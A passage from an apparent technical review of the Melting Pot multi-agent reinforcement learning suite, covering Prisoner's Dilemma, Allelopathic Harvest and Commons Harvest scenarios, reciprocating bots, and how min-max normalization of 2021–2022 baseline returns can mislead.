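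The best-responding agent also needs to know what kind of partner it has. A pure cooperator and a harsh reciprocator behave the same until another player takes one of their coins. At ten coins of each colour per 100 steps, taking one coin as a test loses the agent about 14 points if the partner is the harsh reciprocator of scenario 2. If the partner is a pure cooperator, exploiting it earns 5 extra points per 100 steps, or about 100 over the next 2,000 steps. Taking one coin doesn't reveal a generous reciprocator, so a careful agent would need to take several. Even so, testing the bots in *Coins* is likely to raise the agent's score in a long episode, because they eventually return to cooperating.

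### Prisoner's Dilemma with tokens

In *Prisoner's Dilemma in the Matrix*, a player who defects can't count on being forgiven. The game uses the same mechanism as the stag hunt and *Running with Scissors*. Players walk around a map collecting tokens, green for "cooperate" and red for "defect", then fire a beam at another player to start an encounter. The eight-player version is called *Arena* and the two-player version *Repeated*.

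The tokens that the two players hold at that moment determine their rewards. Each player starts with one token of each colour, and the more of one colour it adds, the closer it comes to playing that strategy outright. If a player holds $\rho_i$ tokens of type $i$, the weight of strategy $i$ is that type's share of its tokens, and its reward $r$ follows from both players' weights:

$$v_i = \frac{\rho_i}{\sum_j \rho_j}, \qquad r = v^\top A\, w, \qquad A = \begin{bmatrix} 3 & 0 \\ 5 & 1 \end{bmatrix}$$

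Here $v$ holds the player's own weights, $w$ holds the partner's, and $A$ is the payoff matrix. Its rows correspond to the player's choices and its columns to the partner's, with cooperation first. Two full cooperators get 3 each, two full defectors get 1 each, and a full defector who meets a full cooperator gets 5 while the cooperator gets 0.

Suppose one player has picked up four green tokens and another has picked up four red ones. Each started with one token of each colour, so five-sixths of the first player's tokens now count as cooperation and five-sixths of the second's count as defection. The formula gives the first player about 0.7 points and the second about 4.0. Both then leave the map, for 50 steps in *Arena* and 5 in *Repeated*, and return with one token of each colour.

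Players can see only their own tokens. To find out what a partner will do, a player has to watch what the partner collects or learn from the result of an encounter.

### Bots that never forgive

Agapiou and colleagues describe six scenarios for *Arena*. In three of them the bots are *grim reciprocators*, which play the grim trigger strategy but differ in how many defections they allow before defecting themselves.

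| Scenario | Focal players | Bots | What the bots do |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 7 | Always cooperate |
| 1 | 7 | 1 | Always cooperates |
| 2 | 6 | 2 | Always defect |
| 3 | 1 | 7 | Turn to defection after one defection |
| 4 | 1 | 7 | Turn to defection after two defections |
| 5 | 3 | 5 | Turn to defection after one, two or three, depending on the bot |

In scenario 3, a bot that suffers one defection defects in every later encounter, whoever its partner is. If its next partner is another bot that has cooperated all along, that bot starts defecting too. Leibo and colleagues described the result in the 2021 version as a "wave of recrimination" that soon has all the bots defecting.

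This spread greatly reduces what a defector can expect to earn. Suppose that players commit fully to one strategy, pair off at random and have ten encounters each. A focal player that always cooperates gets 30 points. If each bot held a grudge only for defections against itself, a lucky defector could get 38, by meeting each of the seven bots once for 5 points each and then getting 1 point in each of its last three encounters. When grudges spread, an agent that keeps defecting can expect only about 21.5 points, because nearly all the bots have turned to defection by the fifth encounter. An agent that defects once by mistake and then goes back to cooperating does even worse, because it gets nothing from bots that have turned.

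The threat is weaker near the end of an episode, when the wave has no time to come back to the focal player, so episodes have no fixed end. After 1,000 steps, an episode has a one-in-ten chance of stopping every 100 steps, so an agent can't plan a safe last-minute defection.

Scenario 4 gives the visitor more opportunity to find out what the bots will tolerate. Under the stated rule, the visitor could defect once on each of the seven bots without making any of them start defecting. It would have to keep track of which bots it had already defected on and know in advance that each tolerates one defection.

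In scenario 0, nobody retaliates, and Agapiou and colleagues write that unconditional defection earns the most. They add that a visitor doesn't know it is playing with unconditional cooperators, a caveat missing from their account of *Coins*. A shortage of green tokens is a clue, because the seven bots all collect them and often use them up. The shortage also makes it hard for a visitor to score well by cooperating, so a low score here may partly reflect too few green tokens.

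### Familiar partners and strangers

In the resident scenarios, focal players also raise their population's score by cooperating with each other, even if no one would punish a defector. When two focal players meet, both of their rewards enter the mean. The pair earns 3 + 3 = 6 points if both cooperate, 5 + 0 = 5 if only one defects, and 2 if both defect.

When a focal player meets a bot, only the focal player's reward counts toward the score. Cooperating with a cooperative bot adds 3 points to the focal total, and defecting adds 5. Defecting therefore gives a higher score even though it lowers the pair's combined reward, unless the bot later retaliates against the focal players.

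In Scenario 1, each of the seven focal players has six familiar partners and one stranger, who always cooperates. If focal players meet everyone equally often and commit fully to their choices, a population that cooperates with everyone averages 3 points per encounter, and one that defects on everyone averages (6 × 1 + 5) / 7, or about 1.6. A population that cooperates with its own members and defects on the stranger has the highest average, about 3.3. Most of the score still comes from how the focal players treat one another, as Agapiou and colleagues point out.

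In Scenario 2, two strangers always defect. A similar calculation gives 2.1 points for cooperating with everyone and 2.4 for defecting only against the strangers. This discrimination is harder to object to, because the strangers defect first and a focal player that keeps cooperating with them gets nothing from them. Agapiou and colleagues recommend cooperating at the start and defecting only against players who have defected.

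### Punishing, persuading and forgiving

The two-player version has ten scenarios and the most varied partners of any game discussed so far. Encounters are also more frequent, with trained agents usually having more than 50 in an episode, all with the same partner.

In three of the scenarios, the bots always cooperate, always defect, or are chosen at random from those two types. Agapiou and colleagues call unconditional defection optimal in all three, but they don't recommend it, because the partner could be a grim reciprocator. Over 50 encounters, an agent that always cooperates with a one-strike grim reciprocator gets 150 points. If it defects once to see what happens, it gets 5 points and then at best 1 in each of the remaining 49 encounters, for a total of 54. Against an unconditional cooperator, always defecting earns 250 points, compared with 150 for cooperating. Defecting therefore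 loses 96 points against the first partner and gains 100 against the second, so it is worthwhile only if the partner is at least about as likely to be an unconditional cooperator as a grim reciprocator.

Agapiou and colleagues say that when the partner may be of either kind, a reasonable policy is to cooperate first and retaliate against defectors. An agent that does this gets 150 points from the unconditional cooperator. An agent that has learned only to defect gets 250 and looks better in that scenario, although it would do far worse against the grim bots.

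Other scenarios call for skills that neither blind cooperation nor blind defection can replace:

- In scenarios 5 and 6 the bot plays tit-for-tat, which means that it repeats whatever its partner did last. In scenario 6 it also defects occasionally for no reason. If the focal agent plays strict tit-for-tat too, one such slip can leave the two taking turns to defect, which earns each of them an average of 2.5 points instead of 3. The agent has to forgive in order to end the cycle.
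- In scenario 7 the bot cooperates for a while and then starts to defect. An agent that goes on cooperating gets nothing from then on.
- In scenarios 8 and 9 the bot begins by defecting and switches to tit-for-tat only if the focal agent punishes it. The agent has to defect until the bot changes its behaviour, and then it has to notice the change and cooperate. In scenario 9 the bot still defects now and then, so the agent also has to forgive.

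Scenarios 8 and 9 are the clearest cases in which defecting helps establish cooperation. An agent that never defects gets nothing from these bots, one that always defects gets 1 point per encounter, and one that defects to punish them and then cooperates ends up with close to 3. A high score in these scenarios is good evidence that an agent can establish cooperation with an unfamiliar partner.

### A flaw in the test, or the skill it measures

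Researchers who use Melting Pot often describe these games as tests of cooperation. *Generalizable Agent Modeling for Agent Collaboration-Competition Adaptation with Multi-Retrieval and Dynamic Generation* (2025), which uses *Prisoner's Dilemma* and other games from the suite, presents the challenge as resisting the higher individual reward of defection and finding a strategy that encourages cooperation. By that standard, scenarios with unconditional cooperators are flawed because defecting earns a higher score than cooperating. In the illustration for scenario 5 of *Coins*, an agent that cooperates gets 50 points and one that defects gets 75.

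The suite's stated aim, though, is to test how agents adapt to new social situations, and whether a partner will retaliate is an important thing for an agent to recognize. Leibo and colleagues acknowledged in 2021 that a rational visitor among cooperating bots should aim to exploit them. Including partners who never retaliate also makes the suite a better test of adaptation, because it prevents a population from scoring well everywhere with a single fixed habit.

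This defence is sound as far as the suite's own claim goes, but it leaves open whether adapting well has to mean exploiting whoever allows it. In *Evolving general cooperation with a Bayesian theory of mind*, Kleiman-Weiner et al. (2025) built the Bayesian Reciprocator, an agent that uses a theory of mind, or a model of other players' minds, to decide how to treat them. In an evolutionary competition, it beat existing fixed strategies and sustained cooperation in a wider range of settings than earlier approaches. Strategies that earn more become more common in such competitions, so one that depends on exploiting unconditional cooperators eventually runs out of them. Melting Pot's bots cooperate just as readily in the next episode however badly the focal agents treated them in the last, so the focal agents can keep exploiting them.

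Reporting the bots' returns beside the focal score would show whether an agent had exploited its partners, but it wouldn't change which agent ranks first. This problem came up in the 2023 contest, in which research teams submitted agents for several Melting Pot games, including *Prisoner's Dilemma Arena*. According to the *Appendix for the Melting Pot Contest 2023 Report*, one team considered it ideal to cooperate with its own agents and defect on all the others, but gave up on this because the two groups are hard to tell apart from the images alone. It trained its agents to cooperate with everyone instead, because it had found that this generally scored higher than pure defection.

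## Allelopathic Harvest and Commons Harvest: conventions and unequal shares

A visitor in *Prisoner's Dilemma* has to find out whether its partners will cooperate, while a visitor in *Allelopathic Harvest* has to find out which convention they follow. A convention is a shared habit that works because everybody keeps to it, even if another habit would have worked just as well. The visitor then has to decide whether to go along with a convention it would not have chosen.

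### Why sixteen players should grow one colour

Sixteen players share a field of 348 berry plants. Each episode starts with all the plants unripe and split equally among red, green and blue. Players eat ripe berries by walking over them, and they can change the colour of an unripe plant with a planting beam. A player gets 2 points for eating a berry of their preferred colour and 1 for any other. By default, eight players prefer red and eight prefer green.

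The more plants there are of one colour, the faster each of them ripens. At every step, an unripe plant ripens with probability

$$p = 0.000005 \times b$$

where $b$ is the number of plants of its colour on the whole map. In an even mix, $b$ is 116 and $p$ is 0.00058, so a plant takes about 1,700 steps on average to ripen, and an episode lasts only 2,000. If all 348 plants have the same colour, $p$ is 0.00174 and the average wait falls to about 575 steps. The number of plants hasn't changed, so the field produces three times as many berries.

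If players eat every berry as soon as it ripens and share the crop equally, each gets about 25 berries per episode from a field with an even mix of colours and about 76 from a field of a single colour. In the mixed field, a player who eats whatever is nearest earns about 34 points. In an all-green field, a player who prefers green earns about 151 points and one who prefers red earns about 76. Even players who don't get their preferred colour earn more than twice what they would if nobody planted anything.

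A compromise helps neither side. If half the field is red and half green, and all players eat only their preferred colour, each earns 76 points. Players who prefer red earn no more than they would if the whole field were green, and players who prefer green earn half as much as they would then.

Raphael Köster and colleagues introduced Allelopathic Harvest in *Model-free conventions in multi-agent reinforcement learning with heterogeneous preferences* (2020). Their version had 24 players, 685 plants and five colours. Its ripening formula included the cube of the number of plants, so rewards rose far more steeply as players agreed on a colour than they do in Melting Pot.

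*A learning agent that acquires social norms from public sanctions* (2021) describes two obstacles to reaching a single colour, the start-up problem and the free-rider problem. The start-up problem is that players have to settle on a colour, and nobody gains by planting alone. In an evenly mixed field, a player who turns one blue plant red adds only about 0.02 berries to the crop over a whole episode, because the loss of blue berries nearly cancels the gain in red ones. Once two-thirds of the field is red and the rest is evenly split, the same action adds about 1.75 berries over the next 1,000 steps. The free-rider problem is that sixteen players share those berries, so the planter gets only about a tenth of a berry and would usually do better to spend the time eating.

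### Joining someone else's convention

In scenarios 0 and 1, four focal players who prefer red join twelve bots. The bots in scenario 0 mostly plant green, and those in scenario 1 mostly plant red. Agapiou and colleagues write that the focal players in scenario 0 have to accept green because they are outnumbered.

Under the ripening formula, the four visitors can lose points by resisting. If they keep a quarter of the field red, the total crop shrinks and an equal share falls from 76 berries to about 47. Even if the visitors eat all the red berries, they average only 66 points, compared with 76 if they had let the field turn green. On these assumptions, resistance raises their scores only if they can keep more than a third of the field red, which would be hard for four players against twelve.

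A population that joins either convention perfectly would earn about 76 points per player in scenario 0 and 151 in scenario 1, where the berries are worth twice as much. Because the same skill earns different raw returns, researchers rescale returns before comparing them across scenarios. *Beyond the high score* (2025) describes how the 2023 contest used the range of the published baseline results to do this.

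Raw returns also depend on how hard the bots work. The 2021 version had a similar scenario, in which four visitors who preferred red joined twelve bots that planted green. Leibo and colleagues report the following mean returns for populations trained on individual reward:

| Learning algorithm | In training, among themselves | Visiting green planters |
|---|---|---|
| A3C | 63.8 | 137.5 |
| OPRE | 61.4 | 140.3 |
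| V-MPO | 33.1 | 125.5 |

All three populations earned at least twice as much among bots that planted the "wrong" colour as they did among themselves. They also earned far more than the 76 points that an equal share of an all-green field would give them. The bots presumably spent so much time planting that they left much of the crop to the populations being tested.

These scores are therefore weak evidence that the agents recognized a convention and joined it. An agent that never plants doesn't interfere with the green planters, and it has more time to eat than one that helps them. It would also score well in scenarios 0 and 1 of the current version, even if it didn't notice which colour the bots prefer. The prosocial populations, trained on the whole group's reward, earned only 14.0 to 39.1 points as visitors. They may have spent time planting while the self-interested agents ate, though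 the returns alone aren't enough to confirm this.

The visitor scenarios of *Pure Coordination* are a better test of convention following, because a player there can benefit from a convention only by following it.

### Enforcing a convention

Scenario 2 reverses the situation. Fourteen focal players, most of whom prefer red, share the field with two bots that tend to plant either red or green. If the bots break the residents' planting convention, Agapiou and colleagues expect the residents to sanction them.

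Players can punish each other with a zapping beam. A first hit freezes a player for 25 steps and leaves a visible mark. A second hit within 50 steps removes the player for 25 steps and deducts 10 points from its score. Offenders are easy to spot because a player's avatar takes on the colour it last planted. After the player eats, the avatar may turn white, which helps to identify players who eat without planting.

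If just a tenth of an otherwise red field is green, the crop shrinks by 18%, because there are fewer red plants and each ripens more slowly. Sanctioning players who plant other colors has its own free-rider problem, since whoever does it loses time for eating while all sixteen players benefit. But the focal score counts the benefit to all fourteen residents, so a population whose members take on this work can score higher for it.

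In the 2021 version, where a single green-planting bot joined fifteen residents, five of the six populations that Leibo and colleagues tested earned 25% to 45% less than in training. Some of that drop may have come from the random draw of focal players, which can leave out the best planters. Returns for the sixth, the self-interested V-MPO population, rose from 33.1 to 60.7. Perhaps its members planted so little that the bot helped them even by planting the wrong colour. A deviant bot does harm only if the residents have a convention, so a high return could mean either that they enforced one or that they never had one.

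### A room of one's own

The *Commons Harvest* games have apples instead of berries, and the danger is that players eat too many of them. Each apple is worth 1 point. Whether an eaten apple grows back depends on how many others are left within a distance of 2 squares:

| Apples nearby | Chance of regrowth per step | Average wait |
|---|---|---|
| 3 or more | 0.025 | 40 steps |
| 2 | 0.005 | 200 steps |
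| 1 | 0.001 | 1,000 steps |
| 0 | 0 | Never grows back |

A player alone with an isolated patch has no reason to take the last apple until the episode is nearly over. With others around, someone else may eat that apple if the player leaves it. If everyone reasons like this, the patch is soon gone for good, which economists call a tragedy of the commons.

In *Commons Harvest: Closed*, the apples are in rooms with a single entrance, which one player can defend by zapping anyone who approaches. A player who controls a room can count on its future apples, so they have a reason to harvest slowly. In the 2021 training runs, the self-interested V-MPO population earned 99.4 points per player in *Closed*, and the prosocial one earned 26.1. In *Commons Harvest: Open*, which has no such rooms, the self-interested population earned 16.3 and the prosocial one earned 65.7.

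Agapiou and colleagues describe four scenarios for the current version of *Closed*:

| Scenario | Focal players | What the bots do |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2, both starting inside rooms | Never zap, and harvest unsustainably |
| 1 | 5, two of them starting inside rooms | As in scenario 0 |
| 2 | 2, both starting inside rooms | Zap, and harvest sustainably if they get into a room |
| 3 | 5, two of them starting inside rooms | As in scenario 2 |

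The focal players are visitors in scenarios 0 and 2 and residents in scenarios 1 and 3. In all four, the recommended strategy is to take a room and keep everyone else out.

Excluding the bots in scenarios 0 and 1 protects the apples, because these bots would strip the rooms. In scenarios 2 and 3, the bots would look after the apples too, so a focal player that keeps them out mainly protects its own income. Leibo and colleagues wrote of the 2021 version that the aim in this game is for agents to secure their independence. A high score in *Closed* shows that agents can defend a resource and harvest it with restraint. It is weak evidence of whether they can cooperate with strangers, since the best-known strategy is to exclude them.

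### Equal means, unequal shares

In the resident scenarios, some of the players shut out of the rooms are focal players. Agapiou and colleagues acknowledge that agents could share more fairly by taking turns harvesting, and together earn just as much. This would require a lot of trust, and they have never seen agents learn it by themselves. They add that even if agents did, it "wouldn't really be rewarded" by the focal per-capita return, which doesn't measure how rewards are distributed.

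In one invented population of five, two players hold the rooms and earn 60 points each, while the other three get nothing. In another, all five take turns and earn 24 points each. Both populations have a mean of 24 and get the same score. If each turn-taker lost just 1 point by changing places, the fair population would average 23 and rank below the unequal one.

The inequality may even out over many episodes. The evaluation draws the focal players at random for each episode, so an agent that starts outside in one may start inside in the next. Agents that all follow the same rule, such as "defend the room if you start in one", would have equal prospects before the episode begins. That is a kind of fairness, but it doesn't help a player who spends the whole episode outside. The score also would be no lower if the same few agents always earned the most.

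### The proposed secondary measures

Agapiou and colleagues propose two secondary measures, both concerning the background players, whom they treat as a rough stand-in for the people deployed agents would affect.

One measure is the background per-capita return, which would be low in scenario 2 of *Closed* if the focal players kept the bots out of the rooms. Some bots, like the altruists in *Clean Up*, earn little no matter who they play with, so researchers have to compare this return with what the same bots earn alongside other focal populations.

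The other measure is how equally the background players' returns are distributed. Leibo and colleagues give a formula for it, which they adapted from work by Perolat and colleagues:

$$Q = 1 - \frac{\sum_{i=1}^{m} \sum_{j=1}^{m} |r_i^+ - r_j^+|}{2m \sum_{i=1}^{m} r_i^+}$$

Here $m$ is the number of background players, and $r_i^+$ is the return of player $i$, with negative returns counted as zero. The fraction is the Gini coefficient, a measure of income inequality. $Q$ is 1 when all the players earn the same positive amount. Leibo and colleagues write that $Q$ is 0 when only one player earns anything, but their formula gives $1/m$, or 0.25 with four players.

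Three invented outcomes for four background players show why both measures are needed:

| Background returns | Mean | Equality $Q$ |
|---|---|---|
| 10, 10, 10, 10 | 10 | 1 |
| 34, 2, 2, 2 | 10 | 0.4 |
| 4, 4, 4, 4 | 4 | 1 |

In the middle row, each of the three poorer players is 32 points behind the richest. The double sum counts every pair twice, so it is 6 × 32 = 192. Dividing by 2 × 4 × 40 = 320 gives 0.6, so $Q$ is 0.4. The first two outcomes have the same mean, and the first and last have the same $Q$, so neither measure is enough on its own to tell all the outcomes apart.

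Leibo and colleagues applied both measures to their 2021 baseline agents. Bots generally earned more alongside prosocial agents than alongside self-interested ones, usually without their returns becoming less equal. *Chicken*, a game in which a player does best by being aggressive towards a partner who yields, was an exception. Prosocial agents greatly raised the bots' mean return there but made the bots' returns slightly less equal, probably because not every bot found a prosocial player to exploit.

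Neither measure would detect the unfairness that Agapiou and colleagues acknowledge in *Closed*, where some of the excluded players are focal. The same formula could be applied to focal returns, though. Of the two invented populations of five, the one that holds the rooms would score 0.4 and the one that takes turns would score 1.

Both measures remain secondary because neither could serve as the single score that Agapiou and colleagues wanted for the whole suite. A two-player game has only one bot, so there is nothing to distribute. In a zero-sum game, a good result for the focal players is necessarily a bad one for the bots, so Leibo and colleagues left these games out of their analysis. They also left out resident scenarios, which have too few bots for a large sample, so their results don't cover outsiders who are in the minority.

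Combining the measures into one score would also require deciding how many points of focal return a given gain in equality is worth. Keeping them separate avoids that decision, but ranking by focal return alone gives equality no weight.

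## The 2022 baseline runs: turning returns into normalized scores

Rewards differ widely from game to game, so Agapiou and colleagues rescale every focal return to between 0 and 1 before comparing learning algorithms. They applied this scale to baseline runs, published in 2022, that show what ordinary learning methods of the time could do.

### Three algorithms and their prosocial versions

The first algorithm, ACB (Actor-Critic Baseline), is a standard method in which one part of the network chooses actions and another, the critic, predicts the reward. The agent learns to repeat actions that turn out better than predicted. V-MPO learns from the better half of its recent actions and limits how much its behaviour can change in a single update. OPRE, the only one of the three designed for games with several agents, chooses among 16 sub-policies, called options, for responding to what the other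 players are doing. During training, its critic also receives the other players' observations.

The networks are small by recent standards, with two layers for processing the image, two layers of 64 units and a memory of 128 units. ACB and V-MPO use the same network and differ only in the loss they minimize.

Agapiou and colleagues also trained *prosocial* agents, which learn from the group's shared reward. They write that they did this for "both algorithms", though they have just described three. *Advantage Alignment Algorithms* (Duque, Aghajohari and colleagues, 2024) lists prosocial versions of ACB and OPRE among its baselines, so V-MPO is probably the algorithm without a prosocial version.

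Each algorithm had three training runs on every substrate, and each agent trained for a billion steps. A run usually produced one agent per player slot. In *Coins* and the two-player matrix games, it produced more, typically five, so that each agent trained with several partners.

The researchers tuned each algorithm's settings, such as the learning rate, on a limited set of substrates. They did not use the test scores for this, but they did use the returns of exploiters, agents that train directly on a test scenario, so the settings were not entirely independent of the tests. The effect is probably minor, because a learning rate carries very little information about how a particular bot behaves.

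### From a return to a score

The rescaling is called *min-max normalization*. For one agent in one scenario, the score is

$$s = \frac{R - R_{\min}}{R_{\max} - R_{\min}}$$

Here $R$ is the agent's focal per-capita return, and $R_{\min}$ and $R_{\max}$ are the lowest and highest returns that any agent in the comparison got in that scenario, so the worst agent scores 0 and the best scores 1. The comparison includes a random agent, which picks its actions by chance and ignores what it sees, and an exploiter, which trains on the scenario itself, for its own reward and for as long as the other agents trained on the substrate. Agapiou and colleagues intend these two as rough lower and upper bounds, and often the random agent does come last and the exploiter first.

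Leibo and colleagues used the same formula in 2021 and published the raw returns, so we can calculate normalized scores from their table. In one *Stag Hunt* scenario, a single focal agent joins seven bots that play stag. The random agent earned 2.7, the exploiter earned 65.9, and an agent trained with A3C, the predecessor of ACB, earned 34.2. The A3C agent's score is therefore (34.2 − 2.7) / (65.9 − 2.7), or about 0.50.

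The exploiter did not come first in *Commons Harvest: Closed*, the game with defensible rooms. In a scenario where two aggressive bots join fourteen focal players, the self-interested agents compare as follows:

| Agent | Return | Min-max score | Score if the exploiter were fixed at 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| V-MPO | 96.8 | 1 | 2.69 |
| A3C | 48.3 | 0.50 | 1.34 |
| OPRE | 47.6 | 0.49 | 1.32 |
| Exploiter | 36.1 | 0.37 | 1 |
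| Random | 0.2 | 0 | 0 |

A3C again scores about 0.50, but for a different reason. In *Stag Hunt*, its lead over random play was half the exploiter's. Here it did better than the exploiter, and its lead was half V-MPO's. In another scenario of *Closed*, the exploiter and the random agent both earned 0.0, so a scale running from one to the other would have had zero length. Using the best and worst performers as the ends of the scale avoids that problem, but the ends then mean different things in different scenarios.

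The scale also depends on which agents are being compared. Adding an agent that earned 97.5 in the *Stag Hunt* scenario would lower A3C's score from 0.50 to 0.33 without any change in A3C's play. Adding an agent can even reverse the order of two others. In an invented example, returns run from 0 to 100 in one scenario and from 0 to 50 in another. Algorithm A earns 50 and 20, for a mean score of 0.45, and algorithm B earns 30 and 35, for a mean of 0.50. If a third algorithm then earns 100 in the second scenario, A's mean falls to 0.35 and B's to 0.325, so A now ranks above B.

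Scores from different papers can therefore be compared only if the papers use the same reference returns. The 2023 contest set its range in advance from the published baselines, and the later Concordia contest used theoretical bounds. It is safest to compare raw returns, and Leibo and colleagues point users of the software to a notebook with the 2022 results.

### What an average over scenarios counts

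Agapiou and colleagues average each algorithm's scores over the three runs and all the scenarios of a substrate. They then report which algorithm did best "on average", but give no formula for combining substrates. The formula matters because *Clean Up* has nine scenarios and *Commons Harvest: Open* has two. Counting every substrate equally would give each *Open* scenario four and a half times the weight of each *Clean Up* scenario, whereas counting every scenario equally would give *Clean Up* as a whole four and a half times the weight of *Open*.

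Suppose, as an invented example, that one algorithm scores 1 in both scenarios of *Open* and 0 in all nine of *Clean Up*, while another scores 0.4 in every scenario. Averaging within each substrate and then across the two gives the first algorithm 0.5, which beats the second's 0.4, but averaging over all 11 scenarios gives it only 2/11, or about 0.18.

Weighting substrates equally also favours families of similar games. *Collaborative Cooking* has seven maps, each a separate substrate, so cooking counts seven times as much as the single game about cleaning a river. Another fifteen substrates, close to a third of the suite, are matrix games played with tokens, so an algorithm that handles tokens and beams well gets credit for it in all fifteen.

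Leibo and colleagues acknowledged in 2021 that any ranking depends on how much weight each scenario gets. Besides the averages, they reported Elo ratings, which are used in chess and based on who beats whom. They calculated these separately for the competitive games and for the rest.

### When the exploiter learns nothing

An exploiter has a billion steps of practice with the very bots it will face, so it ought to do well. In sixteen scenarios, Agapiou and colleagues found one that was no better than random:

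| Substrate | Scenarios |
|---|---|
| *Clean Up* | 1 |
| *Collaborative Cooking*: *Asymmetric*, *Circuit*, *Cramped* and *Figure Eight* | 2 on each map |
| *Commons Harvest: Closed* | 3 |
| *Paintball: King of the Hill* | 0, 1 and 3 |
| *Predator Prey: Random Forest* | 3 |
| *Running with Scissors in the Matrix: Repeated* | 0 to 4 |
| *Territory: Inside Out* | 1 |

A new exploiter, trained with OPRE instead of ACB, did very well and fixed the five cases in *Running with Scissors*. The other eleven cases were left unchanged.

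Leibo and colleagues had seen similar failures in 2021 and offered two explanations. In competitive games, the bots can be too strong to learn from. A beginner that loses every match to an expert gets no information about what to do differently, whereas agents that train among themselves start against other beginners and improve together. In games that need cooperation, such as *Clean Up*, a group of exploiters can fail together because each learns for its own reward, while the test scores the focal group's mean reward. Leibo and colleagues suggest that exploiters which share rewards within their group might give a better upper bound.

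In the cooking scenarios on the list, the bots never move, so the focal players have to make the soup without them. They get no reward until they finish the whole recipe. An exploiter that never happens to finish one therefore gets no reward to learn from.

When an exploiter fails, the other agents' normalized scores look better. In scenario 1 of *Clean Up*, for example, the three bots eat and never clean. In 2021 the exploiter earned 0.0 there, as did all three self-interested populations. The prosocial V-MPO population had the best result, 28.4 apples per player, so it gets a score of 1. The exploiter earned 722.6 in scenario 0, where the bots do the cleaning, but nobody knows how many apples four competent players could get in scenario 1. A score of 1 there means only that no agent in the comparison did better, and Agapiou and colleagues warn that the normalized scores look artificially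 high in such cases.

### A bad cook who stays out of the way

The lower reference can also fail. In *Collaborative Cooking*, which is based on the video game *Overcooked*, players fetch tomatoes, cook them, plate the soup and deliver it, and they share the reward for every soup. In scenario 0 of the two-player maps, one focal agent works with a skilled chef bot.

Agapiou and colleagues report that the random agent outperformed every other agent in this scenario. It more or less moved aimlessly in a corner while the bot cooked, whereas the trained agents moved about with more purpose and got in the bot's way. Because the best performer is assigned a score of 1, the random agent's return sets the top of the scale for this scenario.

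They do not say which maps they mean, and the explanation can't hold equally for all of them. On *Cramped*, the two players share a small room and collide easily. On *Forced*, the bot can reach only the tomatoes and plates, and the focal agent must cook and deliver, so a partner that only stays out of the way would leave both players with no reward.

The 2021 results show the same thing in numbers. In the first scenario of a four-player kitchen called *Impassable*, one focal agent joined three bots:

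| Agent | Return | Min-max score |
|---|---|---|
| Exploiter | 268.9 | 1 |
| A3C | 211.7 | 0.60 |
| Prosocial A3C | 203.0 | 0.54 |
| Random | 198.6 | 0.51 |
| OPRE | 193.0 | 0.47 |
| Prosocial OPRE | 192.6 | 0.47 |
| Prosocial V-MPO | 165.2 | 0.28 |
| V-MPO | 125.0 | 0 |

All six trained populations had earned 0.0 in training, and none had learned to make soup. The A3C agent still scores 0.60, almost entirely because three unfamiliar co-players could make soup. If random play were fixed at 0, it would score 0.19.

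This seriously weakens a high score as evidence of cooperation with unfamiliar partners. The return in this kitchen depends mostly on how good the partners are and how little the newcomer disturbs them. Keeping out of a competent stranger's way is a social skill of a sort, but the random agent does it without taking the other players into account.

In two other cases, scenario 3 of *Territory: Rooms* and scenario 5 of *Territory: Inside Out*, the random agent did better than some trained agents but worse than most.

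### How a terrible random agent flatters everyone in Coins

In *Coins*, where a player loses 2 points whenever its partner takes a coin of its colour, the random agent causes the opposite problem: it does so badly that everyone else gets a high normalized score. To illustrate with invented figures, suppose again that 100 coins appear, 50 of each colour, and that the partner is the harsh reciprocator, which defects after losing a single coin.

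A random agent collects 5 coins of each colour by chance, for 10 points. It keeps triggering the bot's retaliation, so the bot takes the other 45 coins of the agent's colour. The agent loses 90 points for these and finishes with −80. An agent that always defects finishes with 0, and one that cooperates finishes with 50.

| Agent | Return | Score if some agent cooperates | Score if the best agent earns only 5 |
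|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperates | 50 | 1 | (not in the comparison) |
| Always defects | 0 | 0.62 | 0.94 |
| Random | −80 | 0 | 0 |

The defector is in mutual retaliation from start to finish but still scores 0.62. If no agent in the comparison has learned to cooperate and the best of them earns only 5 points, the defector's score rises to 0.94. If zero on the scale were the return from mutual defection, the defector would score 0.

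Agapiou and colleagues watched their agents play *Coins* and saw that none had learned to cooperate. The normalized scores were still high in all seven scenarios, so a reader with only the scores would have concluded that the agents had learned to cooperate.

### What the runs found

ACB had the highest average, followed by V-MPO and then OPRE. Agapiou and colleagues ask readers not to judge the algorithms by this ranking, because the team did not tune each one carefully or try to get the best possible results. Three runs per substrate are also too few to rank algorithms with similar averages.

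In 2021, V-MPO ranked first, OPRE second and A3C last. In 2022, ACB ranked first. ACB is A3C plus PopArt, a component that rescales the agent's internal estimates of reward so that the same settings work in games with very small and very large rewards. V-MPO already had PopArt in 2021, and Agapiou and colleagues think that adding it to A3C explains most of the change in ranking.

OPRE also got PopArt but fell to last place. Melting Pot 2.0 suggests that PopArt may have helped ACB more, that the new scenarios may be harder for OPRE, or that the move to different hardware may have affected the algorithms differently. OPRE's critic had also changed. In 2021 it received a separate summary of each of the other players, but in 2022 it received their average, which doesn't show which player is doing what in a game with many players.

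The explanation is plausible, but the researchers changed the scenarios, the settings and the hardware at the same time, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of PopArt. That would require training ACB with and without PopArt and testing both versions on the same scenarios. If the explanation is right, the largest shift in the ranking came from a numerical adjustment to training that has nothing to do with other players.

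Leibo and colleagues found that the three algorithms in the 2021 ranking did about equally well in mixed-motive games, but that V-MPO did better than the other two in competitive ones. In one scenario of *King of the Hill*, a fight between two teams of four, V-MPO earned 627.8, while A3C earned −895.0 and OPRE −942.4. Results like these raise V-MPO's average a great deal, but they are not evidence that its agents cooperated better.

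Agapiou and colleagues found no generalization on three groups of games (*Collaborative Cooking*, *Running with Scissors* and *Paintball: Capture the Flag*), where scores were very close to random. In most of the others, the agents beat random play but left a lot of room for improvement.

The researchers say the cooking scores look so low because they trained the agents without extra rewards for steps toward a finished soup. Most earlier research on this game used such rewards, and Melting Pot offers them as an option, but the researchers left it off to treat all the substrates alike. A later team could switch it on for training. Its agents might then beat the 2022 baselines by a wide margin simply because they had learned to cook, and the gain would be little evidence of how they deal with strangers.

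### Selfish and prosocial training

Overall, the prosocial agents scored lower than the self-interested ones. Agapiou and colleagues give two reasons why learning from a shared reward is hard. When sixteen players split everything they earn, an agent can barely tell which of its own actions helped. It can also become a "lazy agent", which does nothing and collects its share of what the others produce.

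*Clean Up* is the clearest exception, as it was in 2021. In the 2021 training runs, the three self-interested populations earned 0.0 apples per player, while the prosocial ones earned 36.9, 72.8 and 188.6.

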